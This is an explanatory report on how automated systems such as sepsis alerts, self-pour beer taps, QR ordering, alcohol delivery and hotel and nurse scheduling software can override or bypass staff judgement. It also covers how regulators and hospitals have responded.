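# When automated systems override professional judgement: failure modes and assurance practices

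## How an automated system comes to overrule staff

An automated decision system uses information about a case, such as a drink order or a patient's blood pressure, to make a recommendation or take an action. Bars, hotels, hospitals and insurers use such systems for decisions that trained staff used to make. Some systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples, while others apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The difference often matters little to staff, since a four-drink limit in a till can overrule a bartender as firmly as a trained model can overrule a nurse.

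Professional judgement is a trained person's decision about a particular case, based on both rules and what that person can observe. A system override happens when an automated output prevails over the judgement of the responsible member of staff. It also happens, less visibly, when the system removes the step at which someone would have made a judgement. In a staff override, a member of staff sets the output aside and acts on their own judgement.

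### From input to action

Several steps lead from the raw information to serving a drink or starting a drip, and people settle most of them in advance. The table follows one bar order and one hospital alert through these steps, using invented numbers. The alert is for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors try to treat early.

| Step | A drink ordered through an app | A patient in an emergency department |
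|---|---|---|
| Input | Drinks on the customer's tab, with times | Temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results |
| Score | Three drinks in two hours | Estimated sepsis risk of 0.7 |
| Threshold | Block the order at four drinks | Issue an alert at 0.6 |
| Protocol | Below four, send the order to the bar | Above 0.6, room the patient and start intravenous fluids |
| Action | The bartender pours | The nurse starts the fluids |
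| Staff override | The bartender sees the customer sway and declines to pour | The nurse sees a reason against fluids and holds them back |

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an example from a Nevada hospital. A sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order fluids for a patient, but the bedside nurse had grounds to refuse because the patient had a dialysis catheter.

A score of 0.7 leads a nurse to give intravenous fluid only because someone set the alert threshold at 0.6 and someone wrote down what nurses must do above it. Those people usually work away from the bedside and made their choices long before the patient arrived. A nurse who objects is therefore challenging the protocol, and whichever colleague has to enforce it, more than the model.

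The bar order's weak point comes earlier, at the input. A tab counts drinks but doesn't record slurred speech. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters, in this case intoxication, so a customer who drank at home starts the evening at zero. The app also allows an action that an attentive bartender would stop, whereas the sepsis alert triggers one that an attentive nurse might hold back.

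### Four arrangements between system and staff

How much a staff member's view counts depends less on the software than on the arrangement in which it is used. There are four such arrangements, and the same model can be used in any of them.

When a system only advises, it offers information and a person decides what to do with it. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record in ordinary language, works this way. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shift attention, confidence and responsibility even when a human operator keeps the final decision. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that began using a tool in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but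 they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that officers relied on the tool too much, since they would also often agree with a tool that was often right, so the more important question is whether they would have noticed when it was wrong.

Advice is binding when the employer's policy requires staff to follow it, even if it looks the same on the screen as optional advice. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert for one of her patients was mistaken because the algorithm took no account of the patient's leukaemia. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review article relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the alert appeared, and that Beebe would have needed a physician's approval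 to override it. Some policies are less strict. A nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that bedside staff there must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. That rule requires them to spend time on each alert but does not dictate the treatment.

Under supervised action, the system acts and staff may step in. Scientific American mentions systems that adjust a patient's oxygen flow with little human input. If a nurse does nothing, the adjustment stands, so she can overrule it only if she notices the problem in time and has a working control within reach.

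The last arrangement removes the contact during which staff would have exercised judgement. At Mount Sinai's cardiac catheterisation laboratory in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya now telephones patients before a stenting procedure, a call that nurses used to make. The laboratory's director credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but nurses lose the chance to hear on the call that a patient is breathless or confused, and to respond. A Mount Sinai nurse told the New York City Council that nurses must still check Sofiya's work, so they exercise some judgement later and less directly. Self-pour taps, which customers operate with a card or wristband, similarly remove the bartender's chance to look at a customer before serving. Nobody refuses an instruction in these cases, so a count of staff overrides would be zero however badly things went.

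Writers on human oversight often use a coarser scheme, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. A person is *in* the loop when approving each decision, *on* the loop when monitoring and intervening in exceptions, and *over* the loop when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Supervised action puts the person on the loop. Where the contact has gone, a manager may be over the loop with nobody in or on it. Binding advice fits the scheme poorly, because the nurse who hangs the fluids is formally in the loop but is not free to withhold her approval.

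### Why "decision support" can work as an order

Software can accurately be called "decision support" even when staff are under orders to respond to what it displays, because those orders come from the employer. A hospital can therefore say in good faith that a tool "supports, not supersedes" its clinicians, as the Nevada hospital's spokesperson did, while a nurse on the ward experiences an instruction.

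American device regulation shows how the gap arises. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but Congress has excluded some decision-support software from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding FDA guidance document, explains the four conditions for exclusion, two of which concern professional judgement. The software must be intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional, which the FDA takes to rule out software meant to "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. It must also be intended to let professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

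All four conditions depend on what the software is intended to do, not on any rule a hospital later attaches to its output. A vendor can build a tool that lists treatment options in order of priority, and a hospital can then, without any change to the code, require its staff to carry out the top option.

Sepsis alerts fall outside the exemption. The FDA's list of device functions includes software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm, because such software gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports time-critical decisions. The software is therefore subject to FDA oversight, but this does not settle whether a nurse may refuse to act on the alarm.

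European law has addressed the same gap by looking at how a system's output is actually used. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and passes the score to other firms. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that producing such a score is itself "automated individual decision-making" under the EU's data protection regulation if the firm receiving it draws strongly on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The ruling concerns credit scoring, and whether it extends to hospital protocols is unsettled. But its test of how heavily the recipient relies on the output is much closer to what staff under binding advice complain about than a test of intended use is.

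### Measuring how often a system is right

Disputes over alerts quickly become disputes over accuracy, and the word covers several different quantities.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system or person flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system or person correctly leaves unflagged. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of true cases among everyone assessed. None of these is what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears, which is how likely this flagged patient is to have the condition. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases:

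PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

The top line is the proportion of all patients who are ill and flagged. The bottom line adds the proportion who are well but flagged.

A hypothetical ward system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, it flags 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950 without sepsis. About 30% of its 135 alerts are correct, which is its positive predictive value (PPV). On a unit where 200 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same software produces 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the PPV rises to 67%. A vendor's PPV from one hospital can therefore be misleading at another, and buyers can learn very little from it without the base rate.

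Overall accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is misleading when true cases are rare. On the first ward the system classifies 89.5% of patients correctly, but a system that never issued an alert would score 95%. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes the same problem in software that sorts bone marrow cells to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The cells that decide the diagnosis may make up only 1 to 15% of a sample, so a model can score well overall by classifying the abundant cells correctly and still miss the diagnostic ones.

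Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the hospital lowers the alert threshold on the first ward, so that sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity falls to 80%. The system now catches 48 of the 50 patients with sepsis, eight more than before, and produces 190 false alerts, 95 more than before. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case causes and on what staff have to do for each false alert. A second look takes a few minutes, but if the protocol requires fluids, some patients without sepsis will receive treatment they do not need.

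### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines it as over-reliance on automated outputs combined with a discounting of contradictory information. The bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. In the ward example, an error of omission would harm the ten patients whom the system missed.

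To measure the bias, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, uses a measure from an earlier review, the rate at which people abandon a correct first judgement for a wrong system output. A simple count of how often people agree with the system would also include cases where the person had no view or had already made the same mistake.

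Experience seems to offer limited protection. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more willing to revise a diagnosis when software disagreed. The evidence on time pressure is less settled than the FDA's guidance implies. The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing one 2004 conference paper, but *Stuck on Suggestions* finds conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The FDA's claim is plausible for emergency care but not established there.

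Automation bias also differs from obedience. A nurse may think an alert is wrong and say so, but still start the fluids because policy requires it. She has already scrutinised the output, so training her to be more sceptical would not change what she does.

### Three kinds of failure

When an automated system and staff disagree and a patient or customer is harmed, the harm usually has one of three causes, each of which needs a different fix.

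Sometimes the system performs badly overall because it has poor inputs, a weak model or a badly set threshold. Testing on enough cases can expose this, and the remedy is to fix the software or withdraw it.

A system can also be right on average and wrong in a particular case. Gitau gives the example of a model that does well on typical cancer cells but fails on a variant most common in high-grade disease, a failure that an average over all the samples can hide. Beebe raised this kind of objection about her leukaemia patient. Even a correct sepsis alert can lead to harm, because the standard fluids can be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys do not work. Better average accuracy would not help that patient. She needs someone nearby who can see the exception and has the authority to act on it.

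Sometimes the system is right and staff reject it. Human factors researchers call this disuse, as distinct from misuse, which means over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse. Nurses in Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describe a stream of alerts that sometimes flagged a bowel movement as an emergency. The Kaiser nurse in Modesto said roughly half of the alerts he sees are false positives. That is one nurse's estimate, but it would mean a PPV of about 50%, well above that of the first ward in the example. On that ward, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 95 times in 135, but would also dismiss the alerts for all 40 patients with sepsis whom the system had found.

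The best argument for binding advice is that staff sometimes ignore true alerts. A hospital where this has happened has a reason to make the response compulsory, but doing so also removes the discretion that protects exceptional patients. How much the hospital gains and loses depends on how often staff are right when they disagree with the system, which sensitivity, specificity and PPV do not measure.

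## Self-pour taps, ordering apps and the missing intoxication check

Venues still have a legal duty to check customers for intoxication when ordering technology means bar staff no longer see them before they are served. *Study finds restaurants, bars still serving alcohol to intoxicated patrons* (Norton, 2024) reports that nearly every American state bans restaurants and bars from serving visibly intoxicated customers. Australian states have similar laws. Venues meet the duty mainly through the intoxication check, in which staff assess a customer's speech, balance, coordination and behaviour before serving alcohol.

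### What a server has to judge

Business Queensland's *Signs that a person is unduly intoxicated* describes the intoxication check in one Australian state. Staff should watch for signs such as slurred words, swaying, fumbled change and trouble following an ordinary conversation. They do not have to count drinks or use a breathalyser.

Many of these signs have other causes, so under the guidance, staff should speak to the customer before reaching a conclusion. A person with a disability may sway or slur while sober, and refusing to serve them could be unlawful discrimination. Someone who shows the signs after buying almost nothing may have been drinking elsewhere, and once staff have ruled out other explanations by talking to that person, they have grounds to treat them as unduly intoxicated.

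Business Queensland notes that the quantity, rate and type of drink a customer has had can help staff assess intoxication, so a bartender might look more closely at someone ordering a sixth beer. But a drink count can only support observation of the customer, because the amount that makes a person drunk varies with size, age, health, food, medication and other factors.

Human servers often fail at this check. Norton reports research in which only 21% of 300 bars and restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area refused to serve actors who feigned drunkenness. *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises* reports a refusal rate of 76.7% at 146 Swedish venues. Technology that removes the check therefore does the most harm where staff were reliably refusing drunk customers.

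The table shows what each of four technologies checks, and who is still in a position to notice that a customer is drunk.

| Technology | What the system checks | Who could still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-pour tap | Volume poured on a card or wristband | Staff who issue or top up the card, and anyone watching the taps |
| QR-code ordering | Payment and table number | Whoever carries the drinks over |
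| Cocktail kiosk | Age, identity and payment | An attendant, if there is one |
| Home delivery | Payment and sometimes age | The courier at the door |

### Ordering by QR code

With QR-code ordering, a customer scans a code on the table, then chooses and pays for drinks on a phone. Staff make the drinks and bring them over. The customer no longer has to walk to the bar, stand there, ask for a drink and pay in front of a bartender, all of which tend to expose the signs on Queensland's list.

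Software companies sell ordering apps partly on speed. Luke Ireland, co-founder of the ordering app Creventa, told the trade publication Drinks Intel that customers could order "in four clicks" with "No barriers". He was talking about sign-up forms and data collection, but customers who order this way also skip the conversation in which staff could notice that they are drunk.

Staff can still check for intoxication when they deliver the drinks, but this is harder. The customer is sitting down, so staff learn little about their balance, and the venue has already taken the money and made the drink. The person who ordered may also not be the person who drinks.

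In August 2026 Liquor & Gaming NSW, the alcohol regulator in New South Wales, issued an alert about customers exploiting that last gap. Social media influencers were publishing the QR code for their table and inviting followers to buy them food and drinks remotely, often aiming to consume everything that arrived. ClubsNSW (2026), which represents the state's clubs, relayed the alert to its members and noted that QR ordering can give staff fewer chances than usual to assess a customer before each purchase. *Venues on alert after viral QR code drinking trend* (Meehan) describes a case in which followers sent two influencers at least eleven rounds at a venue near the Sydney Opera House. The influencers' video showed staff asking why so many orders were coming through. More drinks then arrived, and staff cut the pair off after the eleventh round.

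Staff did override the system in that case, but late. A simple limit on drinks per table could have helped them, because it would have stopped the orders whoever was paying. A limit per customer account would not have stopped them if each follower bought a single round. The regulator responded by reminding venues that their obligations are the same however an order arrives. That makes clear who is responsible, but it doesn't give staff another chance to check whether a customer is intoxicated.

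Before the alert, Kowalski, Livingston and colleagues (2023) had addressed the issue in *The impact of tableside ordering technologies on alcohol sales to the intoxicated*, a short article in *Drug and Alcohol Review*.

Venues can also restore some contact between staff and customers. For takeaway cocktails, Modern Restaurant Management's *To-Go Mixed Drinks Mean More Opportunities for Both Revenue and Liability* suggests asking customers to recite their whole order before receiving it, on the reasoning that someone who can do so is probably not noticeably drunk. It also suggests making customers collect their drinks inside, so that staff can watch them walk. A waiter bringing a QR order could similarly ask the table to confirm it aloud. These suggestions are meant to reduce legal risk, and a practised drinker might well recite the order correctly while drunk.

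### Kiosks and automated age checks

In *Florida Start-Up Uses Self-Service Screens, AI To Automate Cocktail Orders*, Haynes (2022) describes kiosks that mix and pour cocktails without a bartender, which TendedBar has placed in American sports stadiums. Customers enrol by uploading a selfie, a photograph of their driving licence and their card details. Software compares the selfie with the licence to confirm the customer's age, and customers then choose from 10 liquors and 18 mixers on a touchscreen. Haynes mentions no step at which anyone assesses sobriety, although a stadium could station an attendant beside the machine.

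Customers enrol only once. A single check at enrolment works for age, because a customer who is over 21 stays over 21, but it cannot work for intoxication, which changes with every drink.

Age is easier to automate for other reasons too. An official document records it, and every customer has a true age against which a tester can compare the machine's answer. Even so, the available methods differ a good deal in what they prove:

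- **A typed date of birth** proves very little. Noyes, Palermo and colleagues (2022), in *Online liquor gets audited*, examined the websites of 213 online liquor retailers in New South Wales in 2018 and found that only 40% asked for one, although state law required it.
- **An identity document** is stronger evidence, unless someone has forged it. PubTIC, an Australian pub trade publication, reports a rise in fake digital IDs. The New South Wales Department of Customer Service advises venues to scan the QR code on a digital ID with an approved verifier app, which is more reliable than judging the screen by eye.
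- **A face match** ties the document to the person holding it, which guards against a borrowed licence.
- **Facial age estimation** needs no document. In England, Cumbria and Lancashire police are giving age-estimation devices to businesses that have failed test purchases, according to McConvey (2026), in *UK police deploy ITL age estimation devices*. An estimate cannot reliably separate a customer of 17 from one of 18, so it works best as a prompt to ask for identification from anyone who looks younger than a higher age, such as 25.

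None of these methods controls what happens after the sale. An adult who passes every check can hand the drink to a sixteen-year-old, so a venue that admits minors still needs someone watching the room.

### Delivery to the door

Home delivery moves the intoxication check to a courier. The Victorian Government's *Attention Delivery Partners*, a label for alcohol parcels, lists the courier's tasks: check the identification of the person named on the order, hand the parcel only to that person, never leave it unattended, and make sure the person shows no signs of intoxication. The courier has to do all this on a doorstep, often within a minute, for a customer who has already paid.

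Many couriers have had no training in checking for intoxication. Mindgardens' *Alcohol delivery services used to extend drinking sessions* explains that drivers in many Australian states do not need the certificate in responsible service of alcohol that bottle-shop staff must hold. New South Wales requires the certificate and an identity check for same-day deliveries. Neither requirement covers next-day orders, which drivers may leave unattended (Medical Xpress, 2023).

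The audit by Noyes and colleagues found that only 5% of the 213 retailers had a website policy on delivering to an intoxicated person, though some may have given their couriers private instructions that a website audit could not detect. After the researchers presented their recommendations, the state introduced the same-day rules, which banned drivers from leaving same-day orders unattended and made it an offence to deliver one to an intoxicated person. Treating same-day and next-day orders differently makes some sense because a parcel that arrives tomorrow is of little use to someone who is drunk tonight, but it makes less sense for people who are drunk most days.

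Some people use fast delivery to carry on drinking. *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a review of earlier research, describes two studies in which customers were able to order while intoxicated. In one, over a quarter of customers said they would have had to stop drinking without the service. The other found that users of on-demand delivery had 75% higher odds of heavier drinking in the past week. This association doesn't show that delivery caused the drinking, since heavy drinkers may be more likely to order. The customers' answers in the first study are more direct evidence, but they depend on people correctly imagining what they would have done.

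Delivery may also prevent some harm. In an Australian survey that Noyes and colleagues cite, 22% of respondents said they used on-demand delivery because they would have been over the legal limit to drive. If some of them would otherwise have driven to a shop, the benefit of refusing intoxicated customers at the door has to be weighed against the risk of drunk driving.

Even a careful doorstep check may miss the danger to people who are dependent on alcohol. Two coronial hearings in Australia found that very frequent home deliveries had contributed to deaths from acute alcohol poisoning, according to *Using Mandatory Sales Reports to Monitor Same‐Day Alcohol Delivery Trends*. A courier sees only one order and a customer who may appear fairly sober, while the retailer's sales records can show a pattern of orders over several weeks. A good system would use both the doorstep check and the sales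 records.

### What a volume counter misses

Self-pour taps rely on counting more than any of the other technologies. CTV News describes the system at Corktown Taphouse in Detroit, where customers show identification, leave a credit card and receive a wristband containing a radio-frequency identification (RFID) chip. They can pour from any of 76 taps, and the system records every ounce. The wristband stops working after 32 US fluid ounces (946 ml) of beer. The customer then has to talk to a "wall ambassador", who looks for glossy eyes, stumbling and swaying before reactivating it.

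The count is exact and carries over between shifts, so staff can use it to check how much a customer has poured, which a busy bartender might forget. But it measures volume rather than alcohol. The same Detroit bar lets customers pour up to 18 ounces (532 ml) of wine. If the beer is 5% alcohol and the wine 13%, the beer limit contains about 37 g of alcohol and the wine limit about 55 g. A wine drinker could pour almost 50% more alcohol than a beer drinker before having to see a member of staff.

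A venue can correct for this by programming the system to count grams of alcohol, but the count, like a bar tab, would still leave out drinks from elsewhere. Ordinary bars face the same risk. A second notice from ClubsNSW (2026) describes a customer who became seriously intoxicated in May 2025 after drinking at two venues in the same Sydney casino complex. The regulator alleges that staff kept serving the customer despite clear signs of intoxication.

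Sharing can also make the count inaccurate. If a customer pours a drink for a friend, the count overstates what the customer has drunk. The friend may then pour a full allowance on their own card, and that card's count will be too low because it omits the shared drink.

Body size matters as well, and the Widmark formula gives a rough idea of how much. The Swedish chemist Erik Widmark developed it in the early twentieth century, and forensic toxicologists still use versions of it to estimate blood alcohol:

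Blood alcohol (%) = 100 × A / (r × W) − β × t

A is the alcohol consumed and W is body weight, both in grams. The factor r adjusts for the share of the body through which alcohol spreads, and is typically about 0.55 for women and 0.68 for men. β is the rate at which the body removes alcohol, roughly 0.015 percentage points an hour, and t is the time in hours since drinking began.

Liquor & Gaming NSW's 2023 self-pour code of practice lets a customer pour up to one 1,140 ml jug of beer, cider or mixed spirits, at up to 6% alcohol, before the card locks. Alcohol weighs 0.789 g per millilitre, so a jug at 6% contains 1,140 × 0.06 × 0.789 = 54 g of alcohol. This is 5.4 Australian standard drinks of 10 g each.

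Suppose a 60 kg woman and a 90 kg man each drink such a jug in an hour. Her estimate is 100 × 54 / (0.55 × 60,000) = 0.164%, less 0.015 for the hour, or about 0.15%. His is 100 × 54 / (0.68 × 90,000) = 0.088%, less 0.015, or about 0.07%. The table adds two further cases in which the counter shows the same figure.

| Who is drinking | What the counter shows | Estimated blood alcohol |
|---|---|---|
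| 60 kg woman, drinks the whole jug | 1,140 ml | 0.15% |
| 90 kg man, drinks the whole jug | 1,140 ml | 0.07% |
| 90 kg man, drank the same amount at home in the hour before | 1,140 ml | 0.15% |
| 60 kg woman, gives half the jug to a friend | 1,140 ml | 0.07% |

All four are above 0.05%, the legal limit for most Australian drivers, but two have about twice as much alcohol in their blood as the other two. These are estimates for typical people. Individuals differ in both r and β, food slows absorption, and someone who drinks a jug quickly will not have absorbed all the alcohol after an hour.

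Neither the formula nor the counter accounts for medication. A customer who has taken a sedative may be unsafe at a blood alcohol level that would barely affect someone else. A breathalyser beside the taps would account for body size and for drinking before arrival, but not for medication. It might also encourage some customers to drink more. In *Cross-sectional measures and modelled estimates of blood alcohol levels in UK nightlife*, researchers told people on a night out their blood alcohol level. Nearly one in four thought they would drink more as a result, and fewer than 4% said they would drink less. Among those below the British driving limit of 0.08%, about 18% considered themselves drunk, and some of them might have taken a reading under the limit as permission to drive.

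### Rules that bring staff back to the tap

Regulators have mostly accepted that self-pour taps measure only the volume poured, and have written rules that require staff involvement at intervals. The rules differ between Ontario, New South Wales and New Hampshire.

Ontario starts from the server. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario's *Responsible Service Tip Sheet* (2017) lists ten minimum requirements, in force since 2011, for what it calls server-initiated dispensing systems. Five of them govern what happens before anyone pours:

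1. Only a person in charge can unlock the master system.
2. Each tap starts inactive, and only a server can turn it on.
3. The system records which server made each activation.
4. The server sets the amount of alcohol for each order.
5. The system cannot take payment directly from a customer, including prepaid credit.

The rest cover what follows:

6. The system shuts off once customers have used the authorised amount, and they cannot restart it.
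7. A server can shut it off sooner if a customer's condition warrants it.
8. The system keeps records of amounts and times for at least 30 days.
9. Any server, manager, inspector or police officer can find out the group's total, however many people paid and however many servers were involved.
10. Customers cannot reach the alcohol in any other way, for example from an unlocked keg.

This restores a staff decision before every batch of drinks and ties that decision to a particular server. The ninth requirement would also cover a case like the influencers' eleven rounds, because the total does not depend on who paid. Its weakness is that it tracks the group's total, not each person's. If four people have poured twelve drinks, the record does not show whether they had three each or one person had nine and the others had one each.

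The ten requirements themselves also do not oblige the server to assess each customer before turning on the tap. The commission expects servers to monitor customers, and it can add a licence condition that makes the system stop after a set amount until a server has assessed the customer's current state. It also treats taps in private dining rooms, karaoke rooms and other enclosed areas as potentially riskier than those in open areas, presumably because a server who cannot see the table has little basis for judging the customers' state when activating the tap.

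The New South Wales code allows only staff trained in responsible service to issue or top up a self-pour card or wristband. Each customer gets one and may not pass it to anyone else. It locks when the customer reaches the volume limit or after six hours at most, whichever comes first, and the customer must then return to trained staff to be checked for signs of intoxication. The venue should also have at least one marshal watching the taps at peak times, at weekends and during major events. Compliance is a condition of its licence, and a breach can bring a fine of up to A$11,000, 12 months in prison, or both.

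Requiring customers to return to staff is the strongest part of the code, but its value depends on how much they can drink first. The code gives three examples of a reasonable limit: the jug, two glasses of wine totalling 300 ml, or three standard drinks. At 13% alcohol, the wine is also about three standard drinks, but the jug can hold up to 5.4 standard drinks. The jug limit may be higher because people often share one, but the code applies it to a single customer's card.

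Under the three-drink limit, the 60 kg woman who drank her allowance in an hour would have an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.08% when she met a member of staff, rather than 0.15%. The man would be at about 0.03% instead of 0.07%. The same number of drinks would still affect them differently, but a lower limit lets staff check earlier on the person for whom the count is most misleading.

Marshals could catch what the card cannot detect, such as one customer pouring for another or a person who was already unsteady on arrival. The code lets venues give marshals other work, including replenishing glasses and checking in guests, as long as it does not interfere with their supervision. That condition may be hard to meet on a busy night, and the code does not require a marshal outside peak times.

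New Hampshire's statute, *Self-Automated Pour Systems*, came into force in September 2025. It limits each activation to 32 ounces of beer or cider at up to 6% alcohol, or 10 ounces of wine, and customers cannot mix types within one activation. The beer limit is at most about 45 g of alcohol, a little less than the New South Wales jug. The licensee must watch the taps constantly and keep video footage for 60 days. The system must also be calibrated every 30 days so that the volume it records matches the volume poured.

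Some of the statute's smaller provisions are well aimed. Staff cannot reactivate a wristband until the customer has finished most of the previous serving, which stops people from stockpiling drinks. Customers who have prepaid are entitled to a refund for what they did not pour, so they have less reason to keep drinking just to get their money's worth.

The New Hampshire statute has a gap at reactivation. New South Wales asks trained staff to look for intoxication at that point, whereas New Hampshire requires the customer to produce valid identification. A separate clause forbids the licensee from letting an intoxicated person use the taps, so a conscientious venue will make both checks together, but the statute does not specify when or how anyone should assess sobriety. A hurried employee could check the name and date of birth on an obviously drunk customer's card without assessing their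 sobriety. Video would help investigators establish what had happened, but it protects people on the night only if someone is watching it.

### Liability and the lack of evaluations

Promoters of self-pour taps sometimes present them as legal protection. CTV News reports that the taps protect the Detroit bar's owner and employees from liability if a customer drives after drinking, but it cites no statute or court ruling. Rules elsewhere give this claim little support. New Hampshire treats each pour as a sale between the licensee and the customer, and Liquor & Gaming NSW holds the licensee responsible for supervision at all times. The system's records could help either side in a lawsuit, because they might show that it cut a customer off at the limit or that the venue topped up the same card three times in two hours.

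No lawsuit or enforcement case centred on a self-pour system appears to be on record. The nearest parallel is a case about pitchers of beer, described in Legal Newsline's *42 pitchers of beer, a car urinated on, a fight and a lawsuit*. After a 21st birthday celebration at an Iowa sports bar, a customer suffered a fractured skull in a fight and sued the bar for serving his attacker too much alcohol. The trial court dismissed the case because the bar had never served the attacker, but an appeals court allowed the claim to go ahead. A shared pitcher separates the buyer from the drinker much as a shared wristband does, so a self-pour venue would be unwise to assume it is safe because its staff poured nothing. However, the appeals court decided only that the injured man could sue, and it was applying Iowa law.

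Researchers do not appear to have published an evaluation of how self-pour rules affect intoxication, refusals or drink-driving either. There is some evidence that enforcing the underlying duty not to serve intoxicated customers can reduce heavy drinking. *Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments* (Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues, 2018) compared drinking in New Mexico before and after the state stepped up enforcement. Among people who had binged in bars and other licensed premises, the share who had eight or more drinks on the occasion fell from 42.1% in 2004–2005 to 22.6% in 2007–2008. The share barely changed among those who had binged at home or in other unlicensed places, which makes a general decline in heavy drinking a less likely explanation.

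That result came from conventional venues, where enforcement gave staff a stronger reason to refuse service. At a self-pour bar, enforcement could have this effect only when a customer has to deal with staff, which is rare if the volume limit is high. Nobody appears to have compared refusal rates at self-pour and conventional bars in the same city, which would show how much this matters.

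## Hotel room assignment and nurse scheduling by software

A self-pour tap takes over one decision about one customer, but software in hotels and hospitals now plans whole shifts. It decides which rooms a housekeeper cleans and in what order, or which nurses will be on a ward next month. Supervisors used to draw up these plans, and staff adjusted them as the day went on. When staff can no longer adjust the plan, it becomes binding and can override their judgement many times in a shift without anyone recording a disagreement.

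### How the software makes a plan

The hotel app HotSOS Housekeeping takes in check-outs, requests for early check-in and guests' VIP status, and an algorithm ranks the rooms that need cleaning, according to Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*.

Nurse scheduling starts weeks earlier. HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed the scheduling tool Timpani with the data company Palantir. According to *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* in Becker's Hospital Review, each nurse has a profile listing their preferences and the roles they can perform. Timpani combines the profiles with forecasts of patient numbers to generate a schedule, which a manager reviews.

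These programs generally have rules that no plan may break, such as a minimum rest between shifts. The employer's other aims go into an objective, a score in which each aim has a weight, and the program looks for the plan with the best score. Anything missing from both the rules and the objective has no effect on the plan, however much it matters in practice.

Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Working Together*, describe a hotel app designed mainly to get particular rooms ready as quickly as possible. It may put a VIP's room first wherever it is in the building. An example with invented numbers shows how this can add work. A housekeeper has four rooms to clean, two on the fourth floor and two on the ninth. Each room takes 30 minutes, and moving the cart between floors takes 10. A VIP is due in 401 and another guest wants to check in early to 901, so the app ranks those two first. The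 housekeeper would rather finish one floor before starting the other.

| Room | Ready after, in the app's order | Ready after, floor by floor |
|---|---|---|
| 401 (VIP) | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 901 (early check-in) | 70 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 402 | 110 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 902 | 150 minutes | 130 minutes |

The app's order has room 901 ready half an hour sooner, but it adds 20 minutes to the job and two more trips with the cart. That may be worthwhile if the guest is already waiting in the lobby, but not if the guest's flight is late or the housekeeper has a bad back. The app can balance these factors sensibly only if its objective includes a penalty for travel and someone keeps its guest information up to date.

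### What housekeepers said the app left out

Between 2020 and 2022, Spektor, Fox and colleagues worked with the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE to study an app they give the pseudonym UpKeep (*Designing for Wellbeing*, 2023). They spoke to 75 unionised housekeepers, all women. Sixty-nine took part in workshops, and five who knew the app well later helped design alternatives.

Before the app, housekeepers received a paper list and cleaned the rooms in whatever order suited them. With the app, most had to follow its order, and at one point a few hotels showed them only one room at a time.

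The app took little account of the state of a room. One housekeeper said that a room left without service for four days could not be cleaned in the usual 30 minutes. Housekeepers tend to have a "station", a block of rooms they always clean and know well, but managers could use the app to send them elsewhere. One woman said she deep-cleaned every unfamiliar check-out room because she could not tell when it had last been deep-cleaned.

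Some hotels' settings sent housekeepers between floors and wings with carts weighing 400 pounds (about 180 kg). The order of rooms could also deprive them of rest. Rooms where the guest is staying on are usually lighter work than check-outs. One woman said she had asked for two check-outs followed by a lighter room, because eight check-outs in a row were exhausting.

Other work never appeared in the app. Guests, including some whose rooms were not on the list, stopped housekeepers to ask for towels or to have rubbish taken away. Linen ran short, and a supervisor then complained about unfinished rooms. One woman said that front-desk staff sometimes entered a request an hour late, so it already showed an hour's delay when it reached her, and she got into trouble for it.

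Union staff recruited the women, many of whom were shop stewards or organisers. The researchers interviewed them remotely and could not see how each hotel had set up the app, or tell whether a problem came from a missing feature or poor training. The study therefore shows what such an app can leave out, but not how common each omission is.

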